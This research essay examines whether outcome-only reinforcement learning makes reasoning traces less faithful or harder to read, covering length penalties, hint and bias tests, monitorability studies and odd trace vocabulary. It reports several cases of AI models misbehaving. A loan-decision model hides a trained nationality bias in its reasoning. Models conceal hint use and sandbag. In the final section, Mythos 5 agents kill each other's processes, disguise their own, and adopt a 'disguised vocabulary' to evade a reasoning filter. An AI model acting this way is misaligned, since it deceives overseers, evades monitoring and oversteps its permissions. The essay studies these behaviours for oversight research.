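In their examples, the penalty removed checks and explanations, which made the traces less complete, but left them in English that anyone with the relevant background could follow. One problem is to count the points where a curve meets an axis, excluding the ends of an interval. In the shortened trace, the model assumes that a certain case has ten solutions, overlooks that two candidates lie on the excluded ends, and arrives at 150 instead of 149. On a multiple-choice question about neural networks, it picks the right option but dismisses many of the others as false without examining them.

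Shortening traces doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Shorten After You're Right* (2026) delays the length penalty until training accuracy is improving steadily, then applies it only to correct attempts that are much longer than the shortest correct one. Traces became 40% shorter on logic problems while performance rose by 14 points, and 33% shorter on mathematics with no loss in performance. Those models had evidently been writing a lot of text they didn't need. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares several ways of controlling length and reports that accuracy in mathematics and coding peaks at an intermediate length. A length penalty can therefore help a model that writes too much, but it can harm one that is already near its best length.

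Finding that length on one kind of problem may not be enough. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026), models that learn to shorten their reasoning in one domain, such as mathematics, become briefer on all tasks. Shared weights might protect readability, but they can also spread a shortcut from problems where it is harmless to problems where it is harmful.

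*Monitoring Monitorability* found that shorter traces tend to be harder for an outside reader to monitor. But the penalty on Qwen3-4B improved one measure of faithfulness. When a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer, the trace was more likely to give the hint as a reason. Shorter traces accounted for only about 41% of the improvement. Earlier work had found a decline, but it counted any mention of the hint, even if the trace then claimed to ignore it.

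### Terser, but not denser

DeepSeek trained its open-weight model V3.2 with a length penalty, which makes the model a good place to look for a private language. DeepSeek also rewarded it for keeping to one language. On logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model's traces begin in mostly complete sentences but later drop verbs such as "is" and "are", omit spaces after commas, and abbreviate the animals' names.

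These abbreviations save letters but not tokens, which are what the length penalty is based on. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. "Cat" and "Bird" take one token whether or not the model abbreviates them. One passage uses 92 tokens in this shorthand and 89 with the words written out in full, so a length penalty would, if anything, slightly favour the full words.

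The abbreviations in reasoning traces look more like human notes, where a shorter word does save effort, than like a language that evolved to save tokens. Reasoning models sometimes reproduce human typing errors too. In one trace, a Chinese phrase contains a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a common mistake among people who type Chinese by pronunciation.

The penalty could still have encouraged the note-taking style as a whole. Leaving out "is" saves a token every time, and training could have reinforced the wasteful abbreviations along with the useful omissions because people use both when they write notes. The examples show that V3.2's shorthand compresses text poorly, but they can't show how much of it training introduced, because they compare early and late parts of a trace, not early and late stages of training.

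A small experiment with Qwen models used word frequencies to study this question. A text that uses eight words equally often can carry up to 3 bits of information per word. If one of the eight makes up half the text and the others share the rest equally, the limit falls to 2.4 bits. This limit is the entropy of the word frequencies. If a model packed more meaning into each token, it should therefore use its vocabulary more evenly, and the entropy of its token frequencies should rise.

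On the same prompts, traces from a Qwen3-4B model trained by reinforcement learning had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token than traces from a version without that training. This is like choosing each token from a vocabulary nearly 40% smaller. Traces from the larger Qwen3-8B also had lower entropy than ordinary answers or text from the base model.

This is only weak evidence against compression. Training might first strip out the varied adjectives and other decoration found in answers written for users, and compress the reasoning only later. Entropy would then fall before it rose, and comparing finished models would not reveal the reversal. Word frequencies also ignore order, so they set only an upper limit on the information in a text. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a strong pressure to fit more meaning into every token. Compression is an even less natural explanation for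 traces that repeat the same odd word several times in a row, as some OpenAI models' do, though the origin of such language is disputed.

People rarely invent a language to solve a problem either. Mathematicians developed new notation for calculus, but they still wrote the text around it in Latin, English or French. The comparison is limited because mathematicians have to explain their results to colleagues, and a model rewarded only for its answers does not. But it suggests that useful compression can come from a few new symbols and much denser prose, both of which a trained reader could follow.

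### What a weaker reader gets from a right answer

Some traces that reach the right answer help a reader much more than others. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. They gave two small models longer and longer openings of a trace, tested whether the small models could finish the problem from each one, and called their average accuracy "transfer utility".

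The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, got 81% of the problems right but ranked 11th in transfer utility. Across the whole dataset, accuracy and transfer utility correlated at −0.39. Roytburg and colleagues take this as a sign that current training produces traces that work for strong models but are opaque to weaker ones.

The pattern is less clear across individual models. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third place in accuracy, came first and third for transfer utility. If each model counts once, the correlation between the accuracy and transfer utility rankings is about −0.17, which could easily be chance with 12 models. Models seem to be able to reach high accuracy and still produce traces that weaker readers can use. Transfer utility was more strongly correlated with trace length (+0.68), with longer traces tending to score higher.

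Roytburg and colleagues then asked whether reward models give helpful traces higher scores. A reward model is a network that scores responses, usually after training on people's preferences between pairs of them. On 1,761 problems that all 12 models had answered correctly, the correlation between a trace's score and its transfer utility ranged from about −0.09 to +0.02.

This supports the view that readability is neutral once the answer is right. The reward models processed the whole text, not just the final answer, and still did not score helpful traces higher. But the comparison includes only right answers, so it cannot show whether readable text makes a right answer more likely.

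Transfer utility also isn't the same as legibility, since the study had no human readers, but it has some practical value for oversight. On mathematics problems, when weak monitors flagged a trace as wrong, they were more often right if it came from a model with high transfer utility. On science questions, this relationship disappeared after Roytburg and colleagues accounted for length, probably because the small monitors didn't know enough science to check the facts.

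### How the answer depends on the task

The length-penalty experiment by Anwar and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much different tasks depend on written steps. The same 200 training steps had very different effects on their three tests.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 77.9% | 58.8% | 19.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 50.4% | 44.3% | 6.1 |
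| Broad academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 78.6% | 75.5% | 3.1 |

Performance fell most on competition mathematics, as expected if long calculations depend most on written steps. The comparison is imperfect because the model trained on science questions, so it may have learned what it could safely omit there, and because the mathematics test had only 60 problems.

Outcome-only reward should preserve the written steps in long calculations. It probably also preserves much of their ordinary language, because the model learned to calculate that way, but this effect is weaker. A shorthand that recorded the same intermediate results just as reliably would be rewarded equally, and one that recorded them more reliably would be rewarded more.

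On easy tasks, the steps become optional. When Tsilivis and colleagues shortened their lists to 11 or 12 numbers, the transformers eventually learned to give the product without reinforcement learning. Once a model can answer without the steps, a trace no longer affects the reward, and its readability is under relaxed selection in the strict sense. The trace may still stay readable for a long time. Good grammar earns no reward on most reasoning tasks, yet models trained without a length penalty generally keep it.

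In the easy case, a length penalty reverses selection, so training favors shorter text. Explanations written for a reader are among the easiest sentences to drop. In experiments so far, the shortened reasoning has mostly stayed in ordinary language with steps missing, rather than becoming a denser code.

The boundary between easy and hard tasks moves as better pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, a trend OpenAI reported. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) cites safety researchers who believe that GPT-6 Astra already reasons less in visible text. A calculation that one generation of models has to write out may be optional for the next, and rewarding correct answers then no longer helps preserve the written steps.

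## Does outcome-only training make traces less faithful?

Outcome-only training sometimes makes traces less faithful. It often leaves the trace with little influence on the answer when a model can do the task without writing anything down, but it tends to preserve or strengthen that influence when writing helps. Separately, studies usually find that traces get better at mentioning what swayed the answer early in training, then stop improving.

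These findings are easy to confuse because each can end with a trace that a reader shouldn't trust, so telling them apart takes earlier measurements as well as the final one. On a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1, a model that falls from 0.6 to 0.3 during training has lost something it had, as cavefish lost their eyes. If it starts and ends at 0.05, nothing has decayed, because there was almost no faithfulness to lose. If it climbs from 0.2 to 0.4 and stays there, training favoured faithfulness for a while and then stopped, but the traces are still more faithful than they were at the start. Only the first case is the kind of loss that relaxed selection predicts.

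### Measuring whether a model uses its trace

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles whose answers a program can check. The tasks include geometry, simple equations, word sorting, matrix rotation and small sudokus. The model could already follow instructions but had not been through reinforcement learning on reasoning. For each task, they ran GRPO on 20,000 examples and rewarded only the final answer.

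They measured causal importance by cutting a trace short and making the model answer at once. Let T be the number of tokens in the trace, pₖ the probability of the model's original answer after only the first k tokens, and p_T its probability after the whole trace. Then

causal importance = (1 ÷ T) × (sum of JS(pₖ, p_T) for k = 1 to T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. If m is the midpoint between p and r,

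JS(p, r) = ½ × [p ln(p ÷ m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − m))] + ½ × [r ln(r ÷ m) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r) ÷ (1 − m))]

This is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.69 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose a trace is divided into four equal parts, and the model's final answer has a probability of 0.10 after each of the first two parts and 0.95 after each of the last two. The divergence between 0.10 and 0.95 is 0.43, so the trace scores (0.43 + 0.43 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.22. If the probability is 0.95 from the beginning, the score is 0, which means the model had settled on its answer before it wrote the trace.

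Yu and colleagues' other measure, sufficiency, is whether the trace points to an answer without the question. They delete every occurrence of the answer from the trace and give the rest to a verifier, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it.

sufficiency = 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times, otherwise 0

A verifier that is given the question can fill the gaps in a vague trace, but without the question it has little information to work from and its answer will usually differ. The choice of verifier made little difference, since changes in sufficiency measured with a second OpenAI model correlated at 0.97 with the first set.

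### Forty tasks

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. These counts are not evidence of a general decline, because each measure would fall on about half the tasks even if training had no consistent effect on it.

The trained model tended to use its traces on the same tasks where the original model did. The rank correlation between the values before and after training was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. Tasks that started low on either measure rarely improved.

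Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Across all 40 tasks, the gain in accuracy correlated with the change in sufficiency (0.57), but only weakly with the change in causal importance (0.17), and that weak correlation could be chance.

The traces show the difference. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines meet. On a task requiring a series of operations on a matrix, it became more accurate while its traces shrank to general plans with no intermediate matrices. The most extreme case came from Llama 3.2-3B, which Yu and colleagues trained on the same tasks. By the end of its training on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, its whole trace was "reasoning process here", a placeholder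 copied from its instructions.

To test whether the traces were useful, the team trained the model again with the same settings but made it answer immediately. The model that reasoned was on average 5 points less accurate than the one that didn't on tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both ended below 0.15, but 18 points more accurate on tasks where at least one had ended high.

We would expect this pattern if selection maintained the trace only where the model uses it. Some ReasoningGym tasks are like the river, where a fish needs its eyes, and others are like the cave, where it doesn't. The second training run makes this reading much stronger because it tests whether the task needs a trace without measuring the trace. The 5-point deficit is harder to interpret. It may be noise, or writing a trace may slightly hinder the model on these tasks, in which case selection would be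 acting against the trace.

Harder mathematics fits the same pattern. On the most difficult level of the MATH dataset, a standard set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Accuracy rose by only 45 points here, so the 50-point threshold describes the puzzles in the main experiment and isn't a general rule. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that trace quality also improved during reinforcement learning in small models whose traces consist of explicit puzzle moves, although the models mostly considered more alternatives and did not search deeper.

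A model can also do without a trace if it has memorised the answers. To create this situation, Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, fine-tuned models on the bare answers to a set of problems, with worked explanations for only a fifth of them, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. On medical examination questions, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 49.5% to 61.2%, but in side-by-side comparisons of correct responses, the explanations were worse than before reinforcement learning. The comparisons rated the quality of the explanations, which is only indirect evidence about whether the model used them.

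### A clear fall in image scoring

The clearest before-and-after drop in how much a model depends on its trace comes from a task that barely requires a trace. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write about a picture's technical quality and then score it. The reward depended on how well the scores agreed with people's ratings. To test whether the score followed the trace or the picture, the researchers replaced each trace with one the same model had written about a different picture.

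The table gives correlations between the models' scores and human ratings on one test set. The trained models received a reward when their score was close enough to the human rating.

| Model | With its own trace | Swapped trace: ratings of the picture shown | Swapped trace: ratings of the other picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 7B after training | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
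| 32B before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| 32B after training | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Before training, both models scored the picture described in the trace, even when they were given a different one. After training, the 7B model mostly scored the picture it was shown. A version rewarded instead for ranking pictures in the right order ignored the swapped trace almost completely. The 32B model still followed the swapped trace more than the picture.

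At the same time, the traces became more informative. When the untrained 7B model scored pictures using the trained model's traces, its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.60 to 0.88. The trained model reached almost the same figure using the untrained model's traces. Training had therefore improved the traces and also made the 7B model depend on them less. The new traces would be more useful for finding out what was wrong with a picture, but might be less useful for finding out why the model gave its score.

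*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) also found that faithfulness generally fell during reinforcement learning in vision-language models, which take both images and text. These models can use the image directly when they answer instead of relying on the trace, which a model doing long division can't do, so the declines may be weak evidence about text-only reasoning.

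Model size seems to matter in both sets of experiments. The 32B image model depended on its traces more than the 7B one. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5B model ended low on both measures for most tasks, while sufficiency generally rose for a 7B model. We would expect the opposite if traces simply became optional as models grew more capable. But each comparison covers only a few sizes of small and medium models.

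### What cutting and swapping can miss

Causal importance averages over the whole trace, so it depends on how much the model writes after it has found the answer. In the four-part example above, adding four parts of redundant checking would halve the score from 0.22 to 0.11, even though the model still needed the first half of the original trace just as much. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) found that as reinforcement learning went on, models repeated their answer more often and did more checking after it first appeared. Some apparent declines in causal importance could therefore come from models becoming more cautious.

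That probably doesn't explain the low scores on ReasoningGym. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, longer traces had higher causal importance (correlation of 0.70), and the lowest scores occurred when traces had almost disappeared.

*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide when to act and when to abstain, found that raw disturbances to the reasoning text mostly detect whether a block of reasoning is present and reveal much less about whether its content matters. The image experiments show why such tests need a control. When Li and colleagues replaced traces with meaningless filler of the same length, the correlations changed by no more than 0.05, even in the untrained models. Those models could evidently score a picture without a meaningful trace, but a wrong trace misled them. During training, they became less susceptible to wrong traces, which is not quite the same as needing correct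 ones less.

Sufficiency is a lenient measure. A trace can omit several steps and still lead the verifier to the same answer. It can also score well by repeating the question, because the verifier can then still read the question after the original is removed. A very low score is therefore more informative than a high one.

*Why2Speak* also found that three training runs with the same reward differed more from each other than runs with different rewards did. The main ReasoningGym results appear to come from one run per task, so the change on any single task may be partly due to chance. The pattern across 40 tasks is more reliable.

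Neither of the measures that Yu and colleagues used detects a trace that determines the answer but gives a false reason for it.

### A bias that the traces did not state

*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary research write-up, describes an experiment designed to produce such traces. The team gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented loan applications listing details such as age, income, occupation and nationality. The model wrote an analysis, then approved or rejected the loan. It earned the main reward for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, but nobody told it this rule. Smaller rewards covered only the format of the response.

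The model learned the rule within about 150 steps. On 2,000 new applications, its decisions followed nationality about 99.5% of the time, but its traces never gave nationality as a reason. They mentioned it in 43.9% of cases, usually in an opening summary of the application, compared with 42.8% before training.

In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, a 65-year-old man spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The shortfall appeared in the trace as a minor concern when he was Canadian, but as a sign of financial strain and a relatively high risk of default when he was American.

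The team then took 1,200 traces that did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and had the model decide again with the old trace in place. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. The decision therefore depended mostly on the trace, and the bias had entered while the model was writing it. These traces could score highly on a test of causal importance even though they misrepresent why the applicant got the loan. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* reported that a model trained on a similar rule still mostly followed the rule without a trace. The two results are compatible if a model can apply the rule directly but follows a finished trace when it has one.

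These traces became less faithful even though their text barely changed. Before training, nationality did not determine the decisions, so a trace that ignored it left out little. After training, nationality did determine them, and the traces still ignored it. The model had never cited nationality as a reason, so it had no habit of doing so to lose, and training had no such explanations to reinforce.

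The team repeated the experiment with rules based on other attributes, namely gender, age, education, occupation and net income. Before each run, they calculated whether traces that used the attribute as a reason were right more often than other traces. Where they were, training tended to make such traces more common, and where they were more often wrong, it made them rarer, as the covariance rule predicts. These changes were small compared with the change in the decisions. The traces often gave the real criterion under only one rule, which approved applicants with a positive net income.

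The result may not extend to strategies that take several steps. The model had also learned to be a polite assistant, which may have made it unlikely to cite nationality in a loan decision. The training also included a KL penalty, which keeps traces close to their original style. In experiments on cheating in programming tasks, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found unfaithful traces in a run with such a penalty and faithful traces in a run without one.

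### Mentioning hints

Researchers can test for unstated influences without training a new bias into a model. A team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, selected the cases where a hint changed the model's answer, and checked how often the model's use of the hint was acknowledged in the trace.

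During outcome-only reinforcement learning, this share first rose and then levelled off. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a plateau well before traces became fully faithful by this measure, and concludes that more reinforcement learning is not enough. The traces ended up more faithful than they began, so this is not evidence of decay, but the plateau makes it less likely that outcome-only training will eventually make them fully faithful.

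A finished model may also fail to mention hints because of another stage of training. In a case study of the open model OLMo-3, Dhoot tested public versions saved after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and outcome-only reinforcement learning. (In preference tuning, a model learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better.) Each of the 100 questions came with a wrong answer planted in what looked like the question's metadata.

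After fine-tuning, the model concealed the hint's influence in 43% of the cases where it gave the planted answer. Preference tuning raised this to more than 50%, and reinforcement learning made no meaningful difference. The preference-tuned model often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign partway through a calculation to reach the planted answer. If Dhoot had tested only the final model, he might easily have blamed reinforcement learning for a habit that came from preference tuning. These results come from one model family, however, and with a different training recipe the problem could arise at a different stage.

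Hint tests cover only the influences a researcher thinks to plant, and they work only when the model follows the hints. The version of OLMo-3 trained with reinforcement learning followed the hints least often, so its concealment rate comes from fewer and possibly less typical cases. A concealment rate can change during training because the model reports its reasons differently, or because it has stopped following the hints it used to report.

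### Monitorability over longer training

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) tracked how well another model could detect hints, cheating and other behaviour from the traces as reinforcement learning continued. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* describes the same pattern in these results and the Anthropic team's, an early improvement often followed by a plateau or decline with longer training.

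A trace can be monitorable without being fully faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication and never writes down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace omits part of the calculation, but a monitor that can fill in the missing fact can still follow it. Monitorability can therefore improve even when faithfulness in the strict sense does not.

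*Monitorability as a Free Gift* followed two small models through 800 steps of outcome-only training on different kinds of data. The table gives the average change in monitorability, on OpenAI's scale from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
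| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figure is the best result from any point in the first 300 steps, so chance fluctuations inflate it and make the later gain look smaller. With the mixed data, monitorability still rose noticeably in the later phase. The averages also mask some losses. When one of the two models, Qwen3-4B, trained only on science questions, its monitorability fell slightly on science and much more on code and on a test for sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability).

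The early gains tended to accompany a fall in entropy, as the model settled into fewer ways of responding, and greater attention to the prompt. They did not come from a closer link between trace and answer, and attention from the answer to the trace was lower where monitorability was higher. Most of the tests work by changing the prompt, so a model that pays closer attention to its prompt could score better without making more use of its reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, however, the scores agreed well with a test that altered the trace's conclusion and checked whether the answer changed too. The agreement was less consistent for the other model.

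Results on difficult problems complicate the idea that traces stay faithful where the model needs them. Average monitorability was 0.21 after training on mathematics problems that the smaller model usually failed, and 0.39 after training on problems it usually solved. The lower score looks like a failure to improve, because rare successes give the algorithm little to learn from. But monitorability was also lower on harder test questions. The paper's suggested explanation is that a model that can't work out the answer uses a hint and leaves it out of the trace. A trace may therefore be most useful to a monitor on problems that are hard enough to require written steps but that the model can still solve.

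In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a statistical artefact made the score on the sandbagging test drop late in a large OpenAI training run. The test compares 30 attempts at each question with an incentive to underperform and 30 without it, and keeps every question on which the incentive seemed to have any effect. If the incentive has no effect, about half of the questions will seem to show one by chance, and the monitor is then marked down for missing sandbagging that never happened. By the later steps, the model was hardly responding to the incentive, so questions kept by chance dominated the score.

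Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the attempts to decide whether the effect on a question is large enough to be real, and the rest to calculate the score. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified, which was too few for the team to report a score. The late part of that run is therefore not evidence of a decline or a plateau.

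## Does outcome-only training make traces harder to read?

Several leading models write traces that are harder to read than those of earlier models, and in a few cases developers saw the change happen during reinforcement learning. Many other capable models still reason in ordinary prose. Developers nearly always combined outcome rewards with other kinds of training, so these observations are better evidence that traces can become hard to read than that outcome-only training is the cause.

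"Hard to read" covers several kinds of text, and one trace can contain more than one of them.

| Kind of text | Example | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Language mixing | A Chinese term in the middle of an English proof | A translation |
| Shorthand | "2♣→cell" for moving a card to a holding space | Knowledge of the task and the symbols |
| Shifted meanings | A familiar word that the model uses as a private label | Many examples of how the model uses it |
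| Repetitive loops | One word or phrase many times in a row | Nothing, if the repeats carry no information |
| Text nobody can follow | Strings of words with no recoverable sense | Unknown |

Language mixing and shorthand are more of a problem for people than for automated monitors, since another language model can translate Chinese or expand an abbreviation. A word whose meaning has shifted is easier to miss, because the sentence may still look normal. A monitor that reads the word in its ordinary sense will misunderstand it.

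### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in the DeepSeek team's paper on the R1 models (*Nature*, September 2025), comes closest to pure outcome-only training on a large scale. The team started with a model that had only been pretrained and gave it no example traces to imitate. They then applied GRPO with two rewards, one for a right answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the correct tags.

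During training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces became far longer. They were also often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek attributed the mixing to pretraining on both languages.

Very little in this run would have kept the traces readable. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, a fortieth of the weight in *DeepSeekMath*, and the team replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. At that weight, the rough equilibrium calculation implies that a reward advantage of 0.01 would multiply the odds of a type of trace by about 22,000.

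R1-Zero therefore resembles the long, weakly restrained run that would test the relaxed-selection hypothesis, but it lacks a clear starting point. A model fresh from pretraining on English and Chinese text does not reliably write long solutions in one language, so R1-Zero may never have had the trait it seems to have lost.

A smaller experiment in the same paper does have a starting point, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from example traces. The team ran reinforcement learning on it and tracked language consistency, the share of words in a trace that belong to the intended language. Consistency gradually fell during training unless the model was rewarded for it. With that reward, consistency stayed steady, while performance was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding.

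This is some of the best evidence that training on outcomes can erode one part of readability, because it compares a model with its earlier self and with a near-identical run. But language consistency is a narrow measure, since a nonsensical trace written entirely in English would get a perfect score. Given the small loss in coding, mixing languages there could be neutral, as relaxed selection requires, or slightly useful.

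After noticing that traces were hard to read, DeepSeek fine-tuned the public R1 model on thousands of readable example traces and then added the language reward. R1's mostly clear reasoning is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning leaves traces readable, though people often cite it as such.

### The odd vocabulary of o3

The best-known strange traces come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. One includes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Words such as "overshadow", "marinade" and "parted" also appear repeatedly where their dictionary meanings make no sense.

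A joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, mainly about training models not to scheme, measured how common these words were. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in o3's traces as in web text from around 2017. A ratio like this can be so large partly because the word is rare in ordinary text. If a word made up one in ten million words of ordinary text, for example, 60,000 times that rate would be six in every thousand, and a reader would still see it several times every few pages.

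The study usually printed randomly chosen traces next to the selected ones, and the odd words were common in both. Their apparent frequency is therefore not just a result of researchers publishing the strangest passages. The words were also more frequent on graduate-level science questions than in tests for scheming. We would expect the opposite if o3 used them mainly to hide bad intentions.

OpenAI's 2026 post on "metagaming" (reasoning about the test or the grader instead of the task) clarified the history of these words. It included traces from o3 before safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow the company's rules. Safety training included supervised fine-tuning on the traces themselves.

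The earlier traces contain ordinary words with new meanings, but not the long runs of repeated odd words. In alignment tests, "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research group, appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The model presumably used it as a label for the kind of test the group is known for.

The two problems therefore seem to have different origins. The repetitive loops apparently came from safety training, or became much worse during it. That stage acted directly on the text of the traces, so the loops are poor evidence about what happens when nobody rewards or corrects a trace. The shifted meanings are a better match for the semantic drift Korbak and colleagues warned about, because they had already appeared during the earlier capabilities training, which relied much more on outcomes. But that stage may have included other pressures, such as a length penalty.

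OpenAI has published few traces from its later models. Excerpts in evaluations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by METR, an independent testing group, still include "marinade" and "illusions". Two published traces from GPT-5.2 are still terse and note-like but have none of the odd vocabulary, though two traces are too few to show that it disappeared.

### Foreign scripts in GPT-5.3-Codex

In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, Apollo Research reports that about 0.55% of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in a non-Latin script. The share was 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for an early version of GPT-5.2. At these rates, a 10,000-token trace would contain about 55 such tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex and one or two for the other models.

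Apollo found that the foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English sentence around them. In an invented example, the model might write "check the 条件 before the loop", where the Chinese word means "condition". A bilingual reader would understand the sentence, and an automated monitor probably would too.

The foreign words were more frequent when the reasoning had already degraded into repetitive loops, so the average could come mostly from a small amount of very bad text. For example, if 5% of the reasoning were 10% foreign words and the rest were 0.05%, the overall figure would be about 0.55%. A monitor would then have little trouble reading most traces but would struggle with a few.

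The count also detects scripts, not languages, so it would miss German or Spanish words in an English trace. The figures do not look like slow decay. The share was slightly lower in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-5 and then rose more than fortyfold. The models come from separate training runs, so a change in the training recipe could easily produce such a jump.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the card puzzle

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) has the most detailed account of traces that became unreadable in training. It describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier Claude models. Usually this means jargon and telegraphic sentences, but rarely, whole passages are almost completely illegible.

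The least readable text appeared during reinforcement learning. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of training, had two older Claude models summarise them and flag anything surprising, and gave the summaries to researchers. In a few training environments, the model's long attempts filled with invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis.

The problem was most frequent and severe in a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model began the puzzle in understandable language, but in most episodes with long reasoning the text gradually became incomprehensible. DeepSeek V3.2's shorthand on logic puzzles also develops partway through a trace, but it stays much easier to follow.

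Anthropic published one passage as an extreme example. The puzzle appears to be a version of FreeCell, a solitaire game where the player can park single cards in a few holding cells. Someone who knows the game can work out part of the argument. "K♣→t2" moves the king of clubs to the second column, "2♣→cell" parks the two of clubs, and a double arrow pointing left seems to mean "requires". The model lists four cards that would all need a cell at once, followed by four skull emojis. There seem to be only three cells, since elsewhere it marks three parked cards as "FULL".

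Other parts of the passage are much harder to decode. Hyphens join nearly all the words, plans begin and break off, and terms such as "chunk" and "rotator" appear without definitions. There is also the German word "verdammt" ("damn") and a long scream in capital letters. The passage looks more like a frantic player's notes than a cipher. A patient reader with the earlier part of the trace and the position of the cards might follow more of it, but few people would call it legible.

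The model usually returned to a more normal style shortly before it called a tool or replied to a person. It could therefore still write normally but had stopped doing so for part of its work, much as the parasitic wasps kept the ability to make fat but switched it off when food was rich. This only partly helps a monitor. Just before an action is the most useful place for the model to state clearly what it is about to do, but its reasons may be in the earlier text that nobody can read.

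Because readability declines within each trace, the evidence about training is harder to interpret. Suppose a model always writes plainly for the first 10,000 tokens and is hard to follow after that. If training lengthens its traces from 8,000 tokens to 20,000, the hard-to-follow share rises from zero to half, even though the writing at any point is no worse than before. Anthropic's account of the card puzzle doesn't give the rate of illegible text earlier in training or break it down by trace length, so it is uncertain how much of that text comes from a change in style and how much from longer traces.

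The denser style also appeared in the model's replies. People who tried early versions complained that the writing was dense and hard to follow in places, and said that the model volunteered explanations of its ongoing work less often. Neglect alone doesn't easily explain this, because developers have the most reason to keep the text that users see clear. But the same weights produce both kinds of text, so a habit that isn't penalized in the trace could spread to the replies.

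Training was not purely outcome-only, because technical errors exposed the traces to supervision in a small fraction of episodes, as with some earlier Claude models. Training influenced the reasoning text of older Claude models even more strongly. Anthropic has said that it directly rewarded the content of traces in models before Claude 4.5, and that later models still learned from older models' traces before reinforcement learning began. A Claude model may therefore start with a style that earlier training deliberately shaped, and the card puzzle could show that style fading in the longest attempts.

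As an experimental check on the document, Anthropic asked another of its models, Mythos Preview, to compare a draft of the safety findings with internal discussions. Mythos Preview listed the legibility of reasoning among the regressions in the draft. It also noted that staff had expected some of the regressions as likely results of decisions to improve the model in other ways, but did not specify which ones. If legibility was among them, its decline was an accepted side effect of some other improvement.

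### A disguised vocabulary

Odd wording can also be deliberate. Anthropic once set Mythos 5 agents to work on mathematics problems and accidentally started some of them in the same directory, where they shared files and limits on how often they could call the model. Many of the agents shut down the others' processes and tried to protect their own, for instance by giving them misleading names.

Some of them wrongly concluded that an automated filter was scanning their reasoning for forbidden keywords and killing any process that triggered it, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Nobody had trained them to write this way, and the change happened within a single task.

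Anthropic observed this in only one faulty set-up, but it means that a strange word in a trace may not come from slow drift. A model has a reason to write less plainly if it believes that something is reading its reasoning and can hurt its chances of success. A monitor might not be able to tell whether a strange word arose by accident over thousands of training steps or the model chose it a minute earlier.

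### Three tests of the same model

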